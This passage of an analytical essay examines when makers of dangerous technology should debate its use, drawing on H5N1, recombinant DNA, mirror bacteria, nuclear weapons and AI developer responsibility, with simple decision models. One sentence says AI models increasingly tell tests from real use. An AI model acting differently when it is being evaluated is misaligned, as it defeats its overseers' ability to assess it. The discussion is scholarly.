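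The decision about further work was the most open. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a US government policy from March 2012 that required officials to weigh the risk of misuse before funding certain projects. The policy would have covered Fouchier and Kawaoka's H5N1 projects if it had existed when they proposed them. A stricter framework followed in February 2013. Among other things, it barred funding for making a more transmissible H5N1 virus unless such a virus could arise in nature and no safer method would answer the same question. The dispute changed what later researchers had to show before they started, but it came too late to affect the experiments that had provoked it.

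A few people did reconsider the original decision to do the experiments. Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, observed that much of the debate had been about disclosure, and asked whether there had been good moral reason to alter the virus at all. He concluded in favor of continuing the research. If he had concluded the opposite, his argument could have stopped only later experiments, since the first ones were already done.

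The case gives some support to Norris Bradbury's argument, in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, that people need to see what a thing can do before they argue about it, but it also suggests that a successful experiment may provide poor evidence for the debate that follows. The ferret experiments answered the important question of whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but they did not settle how dangerous the new viruses were. The majority of the board thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, while the minority thought that Fouchier's did. According to the WHO's report on the Geneva meeting, the data left room for this disagreement because both teams had set out to show that transmission was possible, and neither had designed its study to measure how deadly or how transmissible the viruses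 were.

The board itself wrote in March that scientists and officials should deal with the risk of misuse early in the research, not "when a manuscript is ready for publication". David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the discussion had taken place "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was one of the first to do this. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of recombinant DNA in Europe, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on his plan to join DNA from a monkey tumor virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight.

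Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that the tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is used constantly in laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the new DNA into bacteria, but he agreed to stop because he could not be sure his staff were safe. Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had inserted an antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*, where it copied itself and worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and it turned to Berg.

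*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other hosts. The paper also advised caution about experiments using animal DNA, but did not ask scientists to defer them.

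By the time of this warning, the general technique already worked and several groups were planning to use it. The signers wanted to stop particular uses before those uses became common, and they admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer, whose own success had prompted the alarm, both signed.

Scientists complied, though many protested. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California, and nearly all agreed that the research should go on under strict rules, which the NIH issued in July 1976. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The biologists had debated early enough to influence which experiments took place, but they had very little evidence to go on.

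### Mirror bacteria, 2024–2026

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024). After considering the possible benefits and risks, they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They feared lasting infections of people, animals and plants, and lasting damage to ecosystems.

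Some of the authors had planned to do the work they were now arguing against. Kate Adamala had worked toward building mirror cells, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the signers included recipients of a three-million-dollar US government grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build them. They gave up this aim when success was still distant. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. Adamala nevertheless told Scientific American that she could list every necessary step and that none relied on a breakthrough that might never come.

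More researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement against creating mirror life. Some of the scientists behind it wrote in Think Global Health that voluntary restraint would not be enough and that governments should make lasting policy. By the summer of 2026 the discussion had turned to where to set limits. Chemists hope to use mirror-image molecules in medicines, so a ban that started too early in the research would stop useful work, but one that started late might leave researchers only a few steps from making a living cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found near agreement that nobody should make the organisms, but much more difficulty in deciding how to prevent it. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that mirror organisms were still hypothetical and that scientists were already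 working on ways to detect them.

### Why the order differed

| | H5N1 bird flu | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed when scientists called for restraint | Altered viruses that spread between ferrets | A working general technique | Mirror-image molecules, but no mirror cell |
| Evidence of danger | Animal experiments that experts read differently | Reasoning about possible hazards | Reasoning about possible hazards |
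| Who called for restraint | A government advisory board, then the researchers | Leading researchers in the field | Scientists who had hoped to make the cells, with experts from other fields |
| Distance from success | None | Several groups were planning experiments | Perhaps 10 to 50 years |

Distance from success only partly explains whether scientists debate early. The mirror-bacteria warning came when success was far away and scientists had little to lose. So did the debate over the hydrogen bomb, which began years before physicists had a workable design. But the recombinant DNA researchers gave up experiments that they could have started at once. And in 2006, the NIH's panel hardly discussed misuse when it recommended the H5N1 work, although the result was still years away.

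Expected benefits may explain more of the difference. The H5N1 researchers believed that a pandemic virus might arise naturally anyway, and that their experiments would help people prepare for it. This gave them a reason to hurry that nobody had for making a mirror bacterium, which would be very unlikely to arise naturally. The physicists who feared a German bomb had reasoned similarly.

The three cases show that the order of building and deliberating varies within one science, so technical work does not require building first. They cannot show how often biologists follow each order, because all three are famous because people argued about them. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls H5N1 "exceptional". In a much less well-known case in 2005, the NSABB also reviewed two papers on recreating the 1918 pandemic flu virus after the work was done, and advised publishing them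 in full. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair during the H5N1 dispute, later wished the board had taken more time over them.

Cases of early restraint are probably even harder to count. A scientist who drops an idea after a worried call from a colleague has no result to publish and little reason to tell anyone. Berg's decision to stop his tumor-virus experiment could easily have gone unrecorded if he had not later led the call for a moratorium.

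## The argument for leaving decisions about use to others

The biologists who called for restraint assumed they were partly responsible for judging how their work should be used. Several leading physicists of the 1940s held, at least in principle, that makers should leave such decisions to the public or to politicians, and some of their reasons are hard to dismiss.

### What the physicists argued

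When Leo Szilard asked colleagues to support his petition against bombing Japan, Edward Teller refused. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he wrote that the accident of having worked out the weapon should not give its makers "a voice in how it is to be used". He argued that responsibility for its use had to pass to "the people as a whole", which could happen only if they knew the facts. Teller therefore felt entitled to press only for an end to secrecy about the broad issues.

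In July 1945 the public did not know that the bomb project existed, so it could not decide whether to use the bomb. Teller understood that the secrecy would end once the military situation allowed, and it ended only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima. Until then, he was deferring to a few officials. He also had his own view about use, and told Szilard that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" because it might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal.

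Teller wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him the moral objections were valid, though he hardly thought he would start protesting. In his view, a maker could withdraw his own labor but should not try to steer what others did with the result.

The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel had made a similar disclaimer in June. Its four members wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" in these matters and "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Yet in the same document they endorsed direct military use. They also gave diplomatic advice, recommending that before using the weapons the government tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the work and invite suggestions for cooperation.

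The panel's members had some excuse for giving an opinion, since the Interim Committee had asked for one and part of the answer was technical. They knew what sort of demonstration was feasible. But whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was largely a political and military question. If they had taken their disclaimer seriously, they could have described only the technical options.

Oppenheimer, who signed for the panel, developed the point about competence in a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948). He said that no scientist can hope to judge what research will eventually do for other people, except to say that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought such efforts had been ineffective and would remain so. At worst, in his view, they served as cover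 for a "corrupt intrusion" into fields where scientists had neither experience nor knowledge.

Oppenheimer did not think this cleared the physicists of guilt, and said in the same lecture that they "have known sin". He also called it tragically naive to expect good science to ensure good use. He did not keep out of such questions himself, and two years later he signed the annex urging the United States never to make the hydrogen bomb.

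Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, objected to the idea that scientists have a moral obligation to see that people use their discoveries well. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, reconstructs his reasoning. If scientists had such an obligation, society would have a right to demand this of them and to punish those who failed. Bridgman thought a free society could claim no such right. Politicians could control the uses of science with the powers they already had, by choosing which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

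Bridgman did consider how science would be used when he chose to. The Harvard Crimson's *Percy Bridgman Bans Fascists in Fiery Manifesto* reported his announcement that he would not help scientists from totalitarian states. According to Salem Press, he hoped to make it harder for those states to misuse scientific information. During the war he volunteered for Oppenheimer's project, and Jalloh found that Bridgman's measurements of materials under high pressure contributed to the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. On Jalloh's reading, none of this contradicts Bridgman's principle, because Bridgman acted voluntarily each time.

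### Mandate and competence

The physicists conflated two arguments that can support different conclusions. The democratic argument is that makers have no mandate to decide how a society uses its weapons or medicines, since nobody elected or appointed them to do so. The efficiency argument is that other people will judge better or with fewer resources. If the physicists at Los Alamos had been wiser than the cabinet, the efficiency argument would have favored letting them decide about the bomb, but the democratic argument would not.

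Teller relied mainly on the democratic argument, but it supports less than he concluded from it. It can show that makers should not have the final say, but not that they should keep quiet. Scientists are citizens too, and citizens do not normally lose their voice on a subject because they know a lot about it. The argument also depends on the public being able to decide, which secrecy prevented.

The efficiency argument for leaving decisions to others depends on what those others know. It was weaker in 1945 than Oppenheimer later made it sound, because hardly anybody outside the project had studied the consequences of atomic weapons. The Scientific Panel noted that its members were among the few citizens who had been able to think about these problems carefully. The Franck committee's physicists and chemists had no training in diplomacy, but they produced a serious analysis of a future arms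 race.

Bridgman's argument belongs with what the philosopher Thomas Douglas calls scientific libertarianism, the view that the state and other outsiders should leave scientists wide freedom to choose their aims and methods. This view does not settle how scientists ought to use that freedom, so people can accept it and still expect scientists to think hard about the uses of their work, just as people who defend free speech can still disapprove of lying.

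### May anyone ignore the uses of knowledge?

Thomas Douglas asks whether any version of scientific isolationism can excuse people from assessing how others will use scientific knowledge. He begins with the strongest version, Full Isolationism, under which nobody, including governments and funders, ever has to make such an assessment before producing or spreading knowledge. Restricted Isolationism exempts only individual researchers and research groups. People who want to hand decisions about use to a government need only the restricted version, since they expect the government to do the assessing.

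Douglas argues against the full version by comparing science with other trades. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider the risk of misuse before making certain weapons or selling them to certain customers. They expect the same of a company whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. A manufacturer may reply that it does not intend the misuse and is not directly responsible for it, but few people think this does more than weaken the obligation. Since scientific knowledge is also a tool that people can use well or badly, Douglas presumes that the same holds for those who produce it.

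An arms maker can choose its customers, while a scientist who publishes a result usually cannot choose who uses it. This difference does not help the isolationist's case, because someone who will have no control over how their work is used has more reason to think about its use beforehand. The comparison applied almost literally to the people at Los Alamos, who were making a weapon.

One defense of Full Isolationism is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas accepts that it may be, but the defense works only if this value outweighs every good or bad effect of using the knowledge. If it did, a government would arguably have to move huge sums from hospitals and schools to laboratories, and support hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science.

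The other defense is that researchers often do not know what they will discover, and even when they do, they may not know who will use it or how. Douglas separates two conclusions that people draw from this uncertainty.

- **Assessing uses is futile.** He thinks this is false. If there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon, and evidence that some group wants such a weapon, misuse is more likely than it would be otherwise.
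- **Assessing uses costs more than it is worth.** He takes this more seriously, because a full study before every experiment would leave scientists little time for science. But a specialist agency could do much of the work, and scientists could use rough rules, such as giving extra thought to research with obvious military applications.

He adds that a government also faces great uncertainty when it decides whether to let companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war, and nobody thinks it may therefore ignore how the rebels will use the weapons.

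Oppenheimer's claim that scientists cannot evaluate the results of their research is a version of the first conclusion. The claim is plausible for the work on elementary particles he described in his lecture, but much less plausible for the bomb, because everyone who knew about the project understood its purpose.

### "Someone else will do it"

Restricted Isolationism allows the further argument that individual scientists have no reason to assess uses, because if one holds back, another will soon make the same discovery. Douglas says he is not qualified to settle the facts, but he raises three doubts.

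The first doubt is that scientists can sometimes slow a field down, as they did with the H5N1 pause, and a delay of months or years may be long enough to write rules or prepare defenses. In that case, though, a few leading laboratories acted together, and most scientists could not do as much alone. The second doubt is that small delays may add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. This is possible, but he gives no evidence of how large the effect is.

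His third doubt is that a person may have reason not to join a group that is doing wrong, even if the group would do just as much harm without them. Many people think this way about their own contribution to climate change. Those who judge actions only by their effects will reject this reasoning, but it explains why "they would have hired somebody else" seems a poor excuse for taking part in a fraud.

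In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) calls the argument that research is justified because someone will eventually do it the "eventual" fallacy. He points out that people who use it to justify dangerous research assume that their own intentions are good, that others would succeed anyway, and that they can contain whatever they make. If accepted, the argument would justify any research, however deadly.

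Koepsell does think the argument is sometimes sound, and he offers a rough test. Let *R* be the risk of the research, *L* the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the same thing, and *P* the potential benefit of investigating it now, such as a defense. A scientist has a moral case for going ahead only if

*L* + *P* > *R*.

He applies the test to research on ice-nine, Kurt Vonnegut's fictional substance that freezes all the water it touches. He sets the risk at 100, the likelihood at 99 and the benefit at 0, so the research fails. Smallpox research also fails now that the disease no longer occurs naturally, with a risk of 90, a likelihood of 70 and a benefit of 10.

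These verdicts are reasonable, but the formula also permits research that protects nobody, such as a project with a risk of 50, a likelihood of 60 and a benefit of 0. Koepsell mistakenly counts the likelihood that others will make the discovery as if it were a benefit, when it matters only because it reduces the difference that the scientist makes.

A better test is to compare what happens if the scientist goes ahead with what happens if they don't. If *H* is the expected harm once the capability exists and *q* is the chance that others will produce it anyway, going ahead adds (1 − *q*)*H* to the expected harm. The research is worth doing only if its protective benefit is greater than that. If *q* is 70 percent, the scientist still adds 30 percent of *H*. This calculation leaves out timing, and getting a dangerous capability five years early can be very harmful if nobody has a defense.

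The argument from replacement also gives little support for leaving decisions about use to others. If holding back is pointless because others will succeed anyway, it may be just as pointless for a government. That would be a reason to build defenses or seek international agreements, but not to let one body rather than another decide about use.

### Dividing the moral work

Thomas Douglas finds the division of moral labor the most promising argument for leaving decisions about use to others. The idea is familiar outside science. The political philosopher John Rawls assigned distributive justice to a society's basic institutions so that individuals could pursue their own ends within them. Similarly, a doctor does what is best for the patient, while a health service decides how to share out money fairly.

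In science, this division of labor would leave researchers to pursue knowledge within limits set by governments or expert bodies, which would assess the likely uses. Douglas gives three reasons this might work well: scientists and regulators would not both assess the same project, people with expertise in security and ethics could do the assessing, and one body could assess a whole kind of research at once instead of each laboratory starting afresh.

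He then raises two objections. The first is that the division works only if the other party does its part, and in 2014 he argued that it mostly did not. Ethics committees looked at how researchers treated their human subjects, but generally had no instructions to consider whether others might misuse the results. Most funders asked about the benefits of research but not about its misuse. His description was fair for most research outside the study of pathogens, where he somewhat understated what governments were doing, given the American funding rules adopted during the H5N1 dispute.

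The objection holds, but it places only a limited burden on scientists. They were excused from thinking about use because somebody else was doing it better. Once that is untrue, they lose the excuse and, like the arms manufacturer, owe ordinary care about their own work, even if the failure is the regulator's fault. They do not have to take over the regulator's job, just as people do not owe the taxes their neighbors fail to pay.

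Makers may also be unable to tell whether the people responsible for decisions about use are doing their part. In 1945 a body was assigned to consider the bomb's use. To the scientists in Chicago, this division of responsibility might have seemed to be working, and they could not know that their petition would never reach the president. Makers who rely on others to judge use need some evidence that those others are doing so.

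Douglas's second objection applies even if the division of labour is perfect. He compares an arrangement in which scientists never assess uses with one in which they make at least a quick assessment when there is a clear and severe danger of misuse. The second adds little work, because such cases are rare, and it might prevent a catastrophe, so it is hard to see how the first could be more efficient.

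This is persuasive, but the burden on scientists is a little greater than he suggests. To recognize the rare dangerous case, a scientist has to glance at all the others, though usually a moment is enough because most research plainly has no route to mass harm. A more serious problem is that scientists who know little about security may see danger where there is none, and valuable work may suffer. How much that matters depends on what they do next. Asking an expert body to look at a project disrupts the work far less than abandoning it would.

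The part of isolationism that survives lets scientists ignore misuse in most research, as long as regulators are doing their part. This will suit most scientists, but it does not excuse those who work on the most dangerous things, who were the ones looking for an excuse. It also counts against the build-first norm in those cases, because a use assessment is meant to inform the decision to go ahead. A scientist who postpones it until the work has succeeded has not done what Douglas asks.

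### Responsibilities that a job does not cancel

Heather Douglas (2003) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* by starting from duties everyone has. People should not be reckless, which means knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, or negligent, which means creating one they should have noticed but didn't. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is responsible if the fire spreads to the neighbors, whether she ignored the danger or never thought about it.

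A role usually adds duties to these general ones. New parents take on duties to their child and keep their duties to other people. Occasionally a role removes a duty, as when a defense lawyer need not report a past crime that a client has confessed to. Heather Douglas argues that this is acceptable only because the legal system gives other people the task of uncovering crime. Science has no comparable system for catching everything that scientists might overlook.

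She also doubts that anybody could build one without taking control of research. Scientists make choices with possible consequences throughout a project, for example when they adjust a method or interpret unclear data, and some of these choices never appear in the published paper. Outsiders who took over the whole responsibility would have to follow the work at every stage and have the authority to change it. Scientists therefore have to accept at least some of the responsibility or give up much of their autonomy.

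This is an effective reply to Bridgman, who wanted scientists to be free both from outside control and from any obligation to consider the effects of their work. But Heather Douglas allows a middle option, in which scientists share the burden with others, as they do when review boards check experiments on people. Her argument also has less force for engineers whose employers already choose their projects, because they have little autonomy to lose.

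One of her main examples is the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe studied this before the test and concluded that it could not happen, and she doubts that anyone outside the project could have done the same. The example shows that scientists must consider what their own experiment might do, but not that they must consider what a president might later do with the result, because another person's free decision comes in between. Thomas Douglas's example of arms manufacturers addresses that second case, since most people hold a seller partly responsible for foreseeable misuse by someone else.

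Jalloh defends Bridgman by comparing science to chess. A player may have a good reason to make a weak move, such as teaching a beginner, but that reason does not make it a better chess move. Likewise, the social effects of a discovery do not bear on whether it is good science. This may be right about what counts as good science, but it does not excuse the scientist. A chess player whose opponent collapses should stop the game and call a doctor, even though no rule of chess requires it.

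Jalloh largely grants this. He writes that the only person near a drowning child has a duty to help, but that this is a general human duty and doesn't come from the role of being closest. Heather Douglas also bases the scientist's responsibility on general duties. On both views, researchers have to weigh the uses of their research, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether they do so as scientists or as citizens.

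### Raising a concern and claiming a veto

Oppenheimer's remark about philosopher-kings points to the best reply to both Douglases. If the people who can make powerful things also decide how others may use them, a small group with technical skill will rule everybody else. Its members may be mistaken or self-interested, and voters cannot remove them.

This is a good reason not to give makers control, but neither Thomas Douglas nor Heather Douglas asks for that. He wants scientists to assess likely uses when deciding what to do themselves, and she wants them to take due care. A maker who judges a use to be dangerous can respond in many different ways.

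- **Raising a concern.** Szilard's petition left the decision with Truman, and so did the General Advisory Committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb.
- **Refusing to take part.** When Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, the work went on without him.
- **Claiming a veto.** A maker might destroy the only copy of a design, or secretly build in a fault, so that the authorities could not use the weapon whatever they decided.

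Only the last of these takes the decision away from the people entitled to make it. Raising a concern gives them information they need to decide well. Refusal is harder to classify, because it changes little when the maker is one of hundreds but amounts to a veto when nobody else can do the work. Even so, a government that forbade refusal would have to force people to build weapons against their conscience. Bridgman's objection to conscripting scientists for society's purposes applies to physicists who leave the work as well as those who stay.

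Letting people raise concerns but not veto work also has a practical advantage. Suppose 20 people work on a harmless project and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous. If their errors are independent and any one of them can stop the work, the chance that somebody does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If they can only object, whoever is in charge will hear one mistaken objection on average and can check it. In practice, colleagues' errors are not independent, so the chance of a mistaken veto would be lower, but it would still grow with the number of people who hold one.

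In his letter, Teller treats having a say in a decision as a claim to control it. His worry made more sense for famous scientists, whose advice can carry authority well beyond their subject. The Scientific Panel's opinion carried more weight with the Interim Committee than the Franck Report did. But the remedy is to hear more scientists and to separate their technical findings from their political opinions. If the scientists in Chicago had stayed silent, the panel's view would only have gone unopposed.

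### A company that leaves use to customers and regulators

A company might train a general-purpose AI model, sell access to it, and say that its customers and regulators are responsible for how people use it. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes dividing responsibility in such cases by tracing the deliberate choices people make at each stage. He holds people responsible according to how specific their intentions were and how far they could foresee the harm.

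| Who | What they choose | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model learns to aim for, its training data and its design | Its basic abilities and tendencies, and its known ways of failing |
| Deployer, often a different company | The audience, instructions, safeguards and warnings | Whether the model suits the job and the people using it |
| User or operator | Particular requests, and what to do with the answers | Deliberate misuse, ignored warnings and failures left uncorrected |

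Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chooses the shape of the die but not which side comes up. It can therefore be responsible for a kind of harm it should have expected, even if it could not predict the particular answer. An adequate warning can move some of that responsibility to the deployer or the user.

Thomas Douglas's three reasons for dividing moral labor support leaving some decisions about use to customers, but not others. A hospital knows its patients and staff far better than the developer does, so it is better placed to decide whether a model should help with patient care. But the developer knows more about how the model was trained and where it fails. If the model can help an amateur make a weapon, the developer can protect everyone with one assessment, while thousands of customers would have to repeat the work with less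 information. It is therefore sensible for customers to decide questions about their own settings and for the developer to decide questions about dangers present in every setting.

His first condition, that the other party does its job, is only partly met. Hilbert notes that American regulators of medical devices, consumer finance and employment have real powers over AI in their own fields. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models across fields, but they cannot set conditions on a model's deployment or order a recall. A developer whose model gives medical advice can expect a regulator to look at it, but has much less reason to assume that anyone with authority has checked for dangers that fall between these fields.

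Customers may not do their part either, because they often cannot see what they would need to judge. Hilbert describes a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth offers it to the public. When something goes wrong, courts find it hard to decide how much each company is to blame. Each company can then assume that another did the important check. Hilbert's scheme mainly helps courts assign liability after someone has been hurt. It may encourage companies to be careful earlier, but it does not ensure that anyone assesses the danger before training.

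The second condition requires the developer to check for clear and severe dangers even if everyone else is doing their part. Companies do something like this when they test whether their models can help with weapons, although a test on a finished model comes after the decision to train it. Before training, a developer does not know exactly which abilities the model will have, so it is in the position of Thomas Douglas's uncertain scientist. It can still assume, as a rough rule, that if the last model came close to giving dangerous help, a more capable successor may well give it.

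Developers also make a version of the "someone else will do it" argument. Hilbert cites the fear that if one company paused to add safety measures, others would keep training and deploying systems without strong ones. A leading company has few rivals, so its decisions probably matter more than those of one scientist among thousands. Even if the fear justifies staying in the competition, it does not justify skipping the assessment or leaving it to customers.

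The worry about unelected rulers applies more strongly to AI than it did to the bomb. The physicists could only advise the government, but a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is deciding what millions of people may do with it. Thomas Douglas's argument supports such restrictions when the dangers are clear and severe. It gives a company much less reason to impose its own view on contested matters, such as which political arguments a customer may ask the model to draft.

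But the democratic argument does not justify leaving every other decision to customers. Someone who buys access to a model has no public mandate either, and the people affected, such as job applicants whom a hiring system rejects, may have had no say. The argument also applies to the decision to build. Officials with legal authority ordered the atomic bomb, whereas a company that trains a model on its own initiative has no such authorization. If the company thinks the public should decide how people use the model, it has the same reason to involve the public before training.

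## How building first changes the later decision: models and experiments

A company that consults the public only after training a model is asking a different question than it could have asked before. Before training, people can weigh the full cost of the project against what it will bring. Afterwards, much of that cost has been spent and can't be recovered whatever they decide, so the same people, with the same values and facts, can reasonably give a different answer.

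### One project, two answers

Suppose that building something costs 60, that using it would bring benefits of 100, and that its use would do an expected harm of 50, all in the same units. Before anyone builds it, the whole project is worth

100 − 50 − 60 = −10,

so nobody should start. But suppose somebody builds it anyway and then calls a meeting about its use. Nobody can get the 60 back, so the people at the meeting should compare using the thing, which is worth 100 − 50 = 50, with leaving it on the shelf, which is worth nothing. They should vote to use it.

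That vote is rational, since the total loss would be 60 instead of 10 if they refused because the project should never have started. The error was to build without first asking whether the whole project was worthwhile, and careful deliberation at the later meeting can't undo it.

Let *V* be the value of use minus the harm, and *C* the cost of building. The timing of the debate changes the answer only when *V* is positive but smaller than *C*, as with an expensive project that turns out mildly useful on balance. If *V* is negative, people should refuse both before and after building, and if *V* is larger than *C*, they should agree both times. A group that builds ten projects like the example loses 100 in total, although all ten of its debates about use end in the right decision.

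The answer also changes early in the work, once the builders have spent 10, a sixth of the budget. After they have spent *s*, finishing and using the thing is worth 50 − (60 − *s*), or *s* − 10, so stopping is better only while *s* is below 10. If the debate starts halfway through, they should finish, because another 30 will buy something worth 50.

People who want a project to survive can exploit this. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the license there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, since past spending is irrelevant to a present decision. But his plan could work even if everyone reasoned perfectly, because the electricity from a nearly finished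 plant can easily be worth more than the cost of finishing it. The mistake is to treat the money already spent as a reason to go on. Senator Denton came close to this in 1981 when he said that ending an unfinished waterway project would mishandle taxpayers' dollars because $1.1 billion had already gone into it.

### Building in order to learn

The best argument for building first is that people may learn something they cannot find out any other way. Norris Bradbury made this argument for the hydrogen bomb.

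Suppose now that building costs 20 and use brings 100. The harm from use is either 0 or 200, with equal chances, and only building will reveal which. If people had to decide about building and use together, they would refuse, because the expected harm is 100 and the project is worth 100 − 100 − 20 = −20. But if they can look at the result and refuse to use it in the bad case, they gain 100 half the time and nothing the other half:

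½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 20 = 30.

The freedom to refuse is worth 50 here, and it turns a bad project into a good one.

Now suppose that in the bad case there is a probability *q* that somebody will use the capability anyway. (This *q* is different from the one in the discussion of Koepsell's test, which was the chance that others would produce the capability in any event.) Use in the bad case is worth 100 − 200 = −100, so the project is worth

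½ × 100 + ½ × *q* × (−100) − 20 = 30 − 50*q*.

This reaches zero when *q* is 0.6 and is negative above that. When *q* is 1, the project is worth −20 again, and the builders cannot act on what they have learned.

The builders may also misread what they have built. If they recognize the bad case only with probability *d*, and use the capability whenever they fail to recognize it, the chance of harmful use in the bad case rises from *q* to 1 − *d*(1 − *q*). If a test catches 80 percent of bad cases (*d* = 0.8) and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody overrides a refusal (*q* = 0.5), the chance of harmful use is exactly 0.6, which eliminates the gain. Experts who saw the H5N1 data still disagreed about how dangerous the altered viruses were, and AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so *d* can be well below 1.

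The calculation also assumes that all the harm comes from use. A virus intended only for study can escape from a laboratory, and a company's staff may start using a model before testing is finished. The expected harm from such events should be added to the 20 that building costs.

Even when the argument from learning succeeds, it does not support the build-first norm as Oppenheimer stated it. To know that the project is worth 30 and not −20, people have to ask before building which results would make them refuse and whether they would really be able to refuse. Asking this is already a debate about use, so the argument justifies postponing the decision about use until the results are in, but not the debate.

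### What makes refusal hard

Once a capability exists, people other than its makers may be able to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways outsiders can obtain a withheld AI model or an adequate substitute. They can steal the weights, benefit from a leak, buy access through intermediaries, or train a cheaper model on the original's answers (distillation). They can also develop their own model or wait for a competitor to release one.

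Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, so the rates for separate routes add up. In his baseline, well-resourced adversaries get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, which implies a 61 percent chance of getting one within one year and 85 percent within two. He chose the rate for illustration, and an adversary who has a capability may not use it, so these figures are not estimates of *q*. They still suggest that a refusal may matter for only a few months.

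Harm done by a rival counts against building if the first builder showed the rival that the thing was possible, as Oppenheimer believed the United States had done for the Soviet Union. It does not count if the rival would have done it anyway. Harm from theft, leaks and distillation always counts, because nobody can steal or copy a model that does not exist. Rivals can also raise *q* by making a company fear losing customers if it holds its own model back.

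Pressure to earn back the cost can change the decision too. Money already spent should not matter, but debts can, because a company that borrowed to build still has to repay its lenders. The company may also bear only a small part of the harm. Commey describes a private lab as maximizing its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. In the learning example, if the company gets all the benefits of 100, it profits from using the capability even in the bad case as long as it bears less than half of the harm of 200. Unless law or conscience stops such a company, *q* is close to 1, and its promise to look at the results before deciding has little value. Making the company liable for more of the harm would lower *q*, and so make it safer to let the company build and learn.

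### Option value and Collingridge's dilemma

Being able to refuse has option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this idea in 1974 for choices such as whether to build on unspoiled land. If people leave the land alone, they can still develop it next year, when they may know more, but once they develop it they cannot restore it. Waiting can therefore be right even when developing the land now has a positive expected value.

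Option value can count for or against building a new technology. Building adds a choice if people can reliably refuse to use the technology once it exists, but otherwise it removes the choice to live without it. People can usually build later what they do not build now, so option value favors waiting whenever they can learn about the harm without building.

To see how large this advantage is, suppose that in the learning example a study costing *s* would also reveal the harm. People would then pay the 20 for building only in the good case, so the plan would be worth ½ × (100 − 20) − *s*, or 40 − *s*. That beats building first whenever *s* is less than 10 + 50*q*. A study costing 15 gives these values:

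| Plan | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, then decide about use | 30 | 5 | −20 |
| Study, then decide whether to build | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building first is slightly better when a refusal is certain to last, and much worse otherwise. The comparison leaves out any disadvantage of delay and assumes that a study can reveal as much as building would. Bradbury denied that a study could do so for the hydrogen bomb. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria thought they knew enough without making any.

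In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general difficulty. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that by the time they know, control is costly and slow (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his shorter statement of the first part: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

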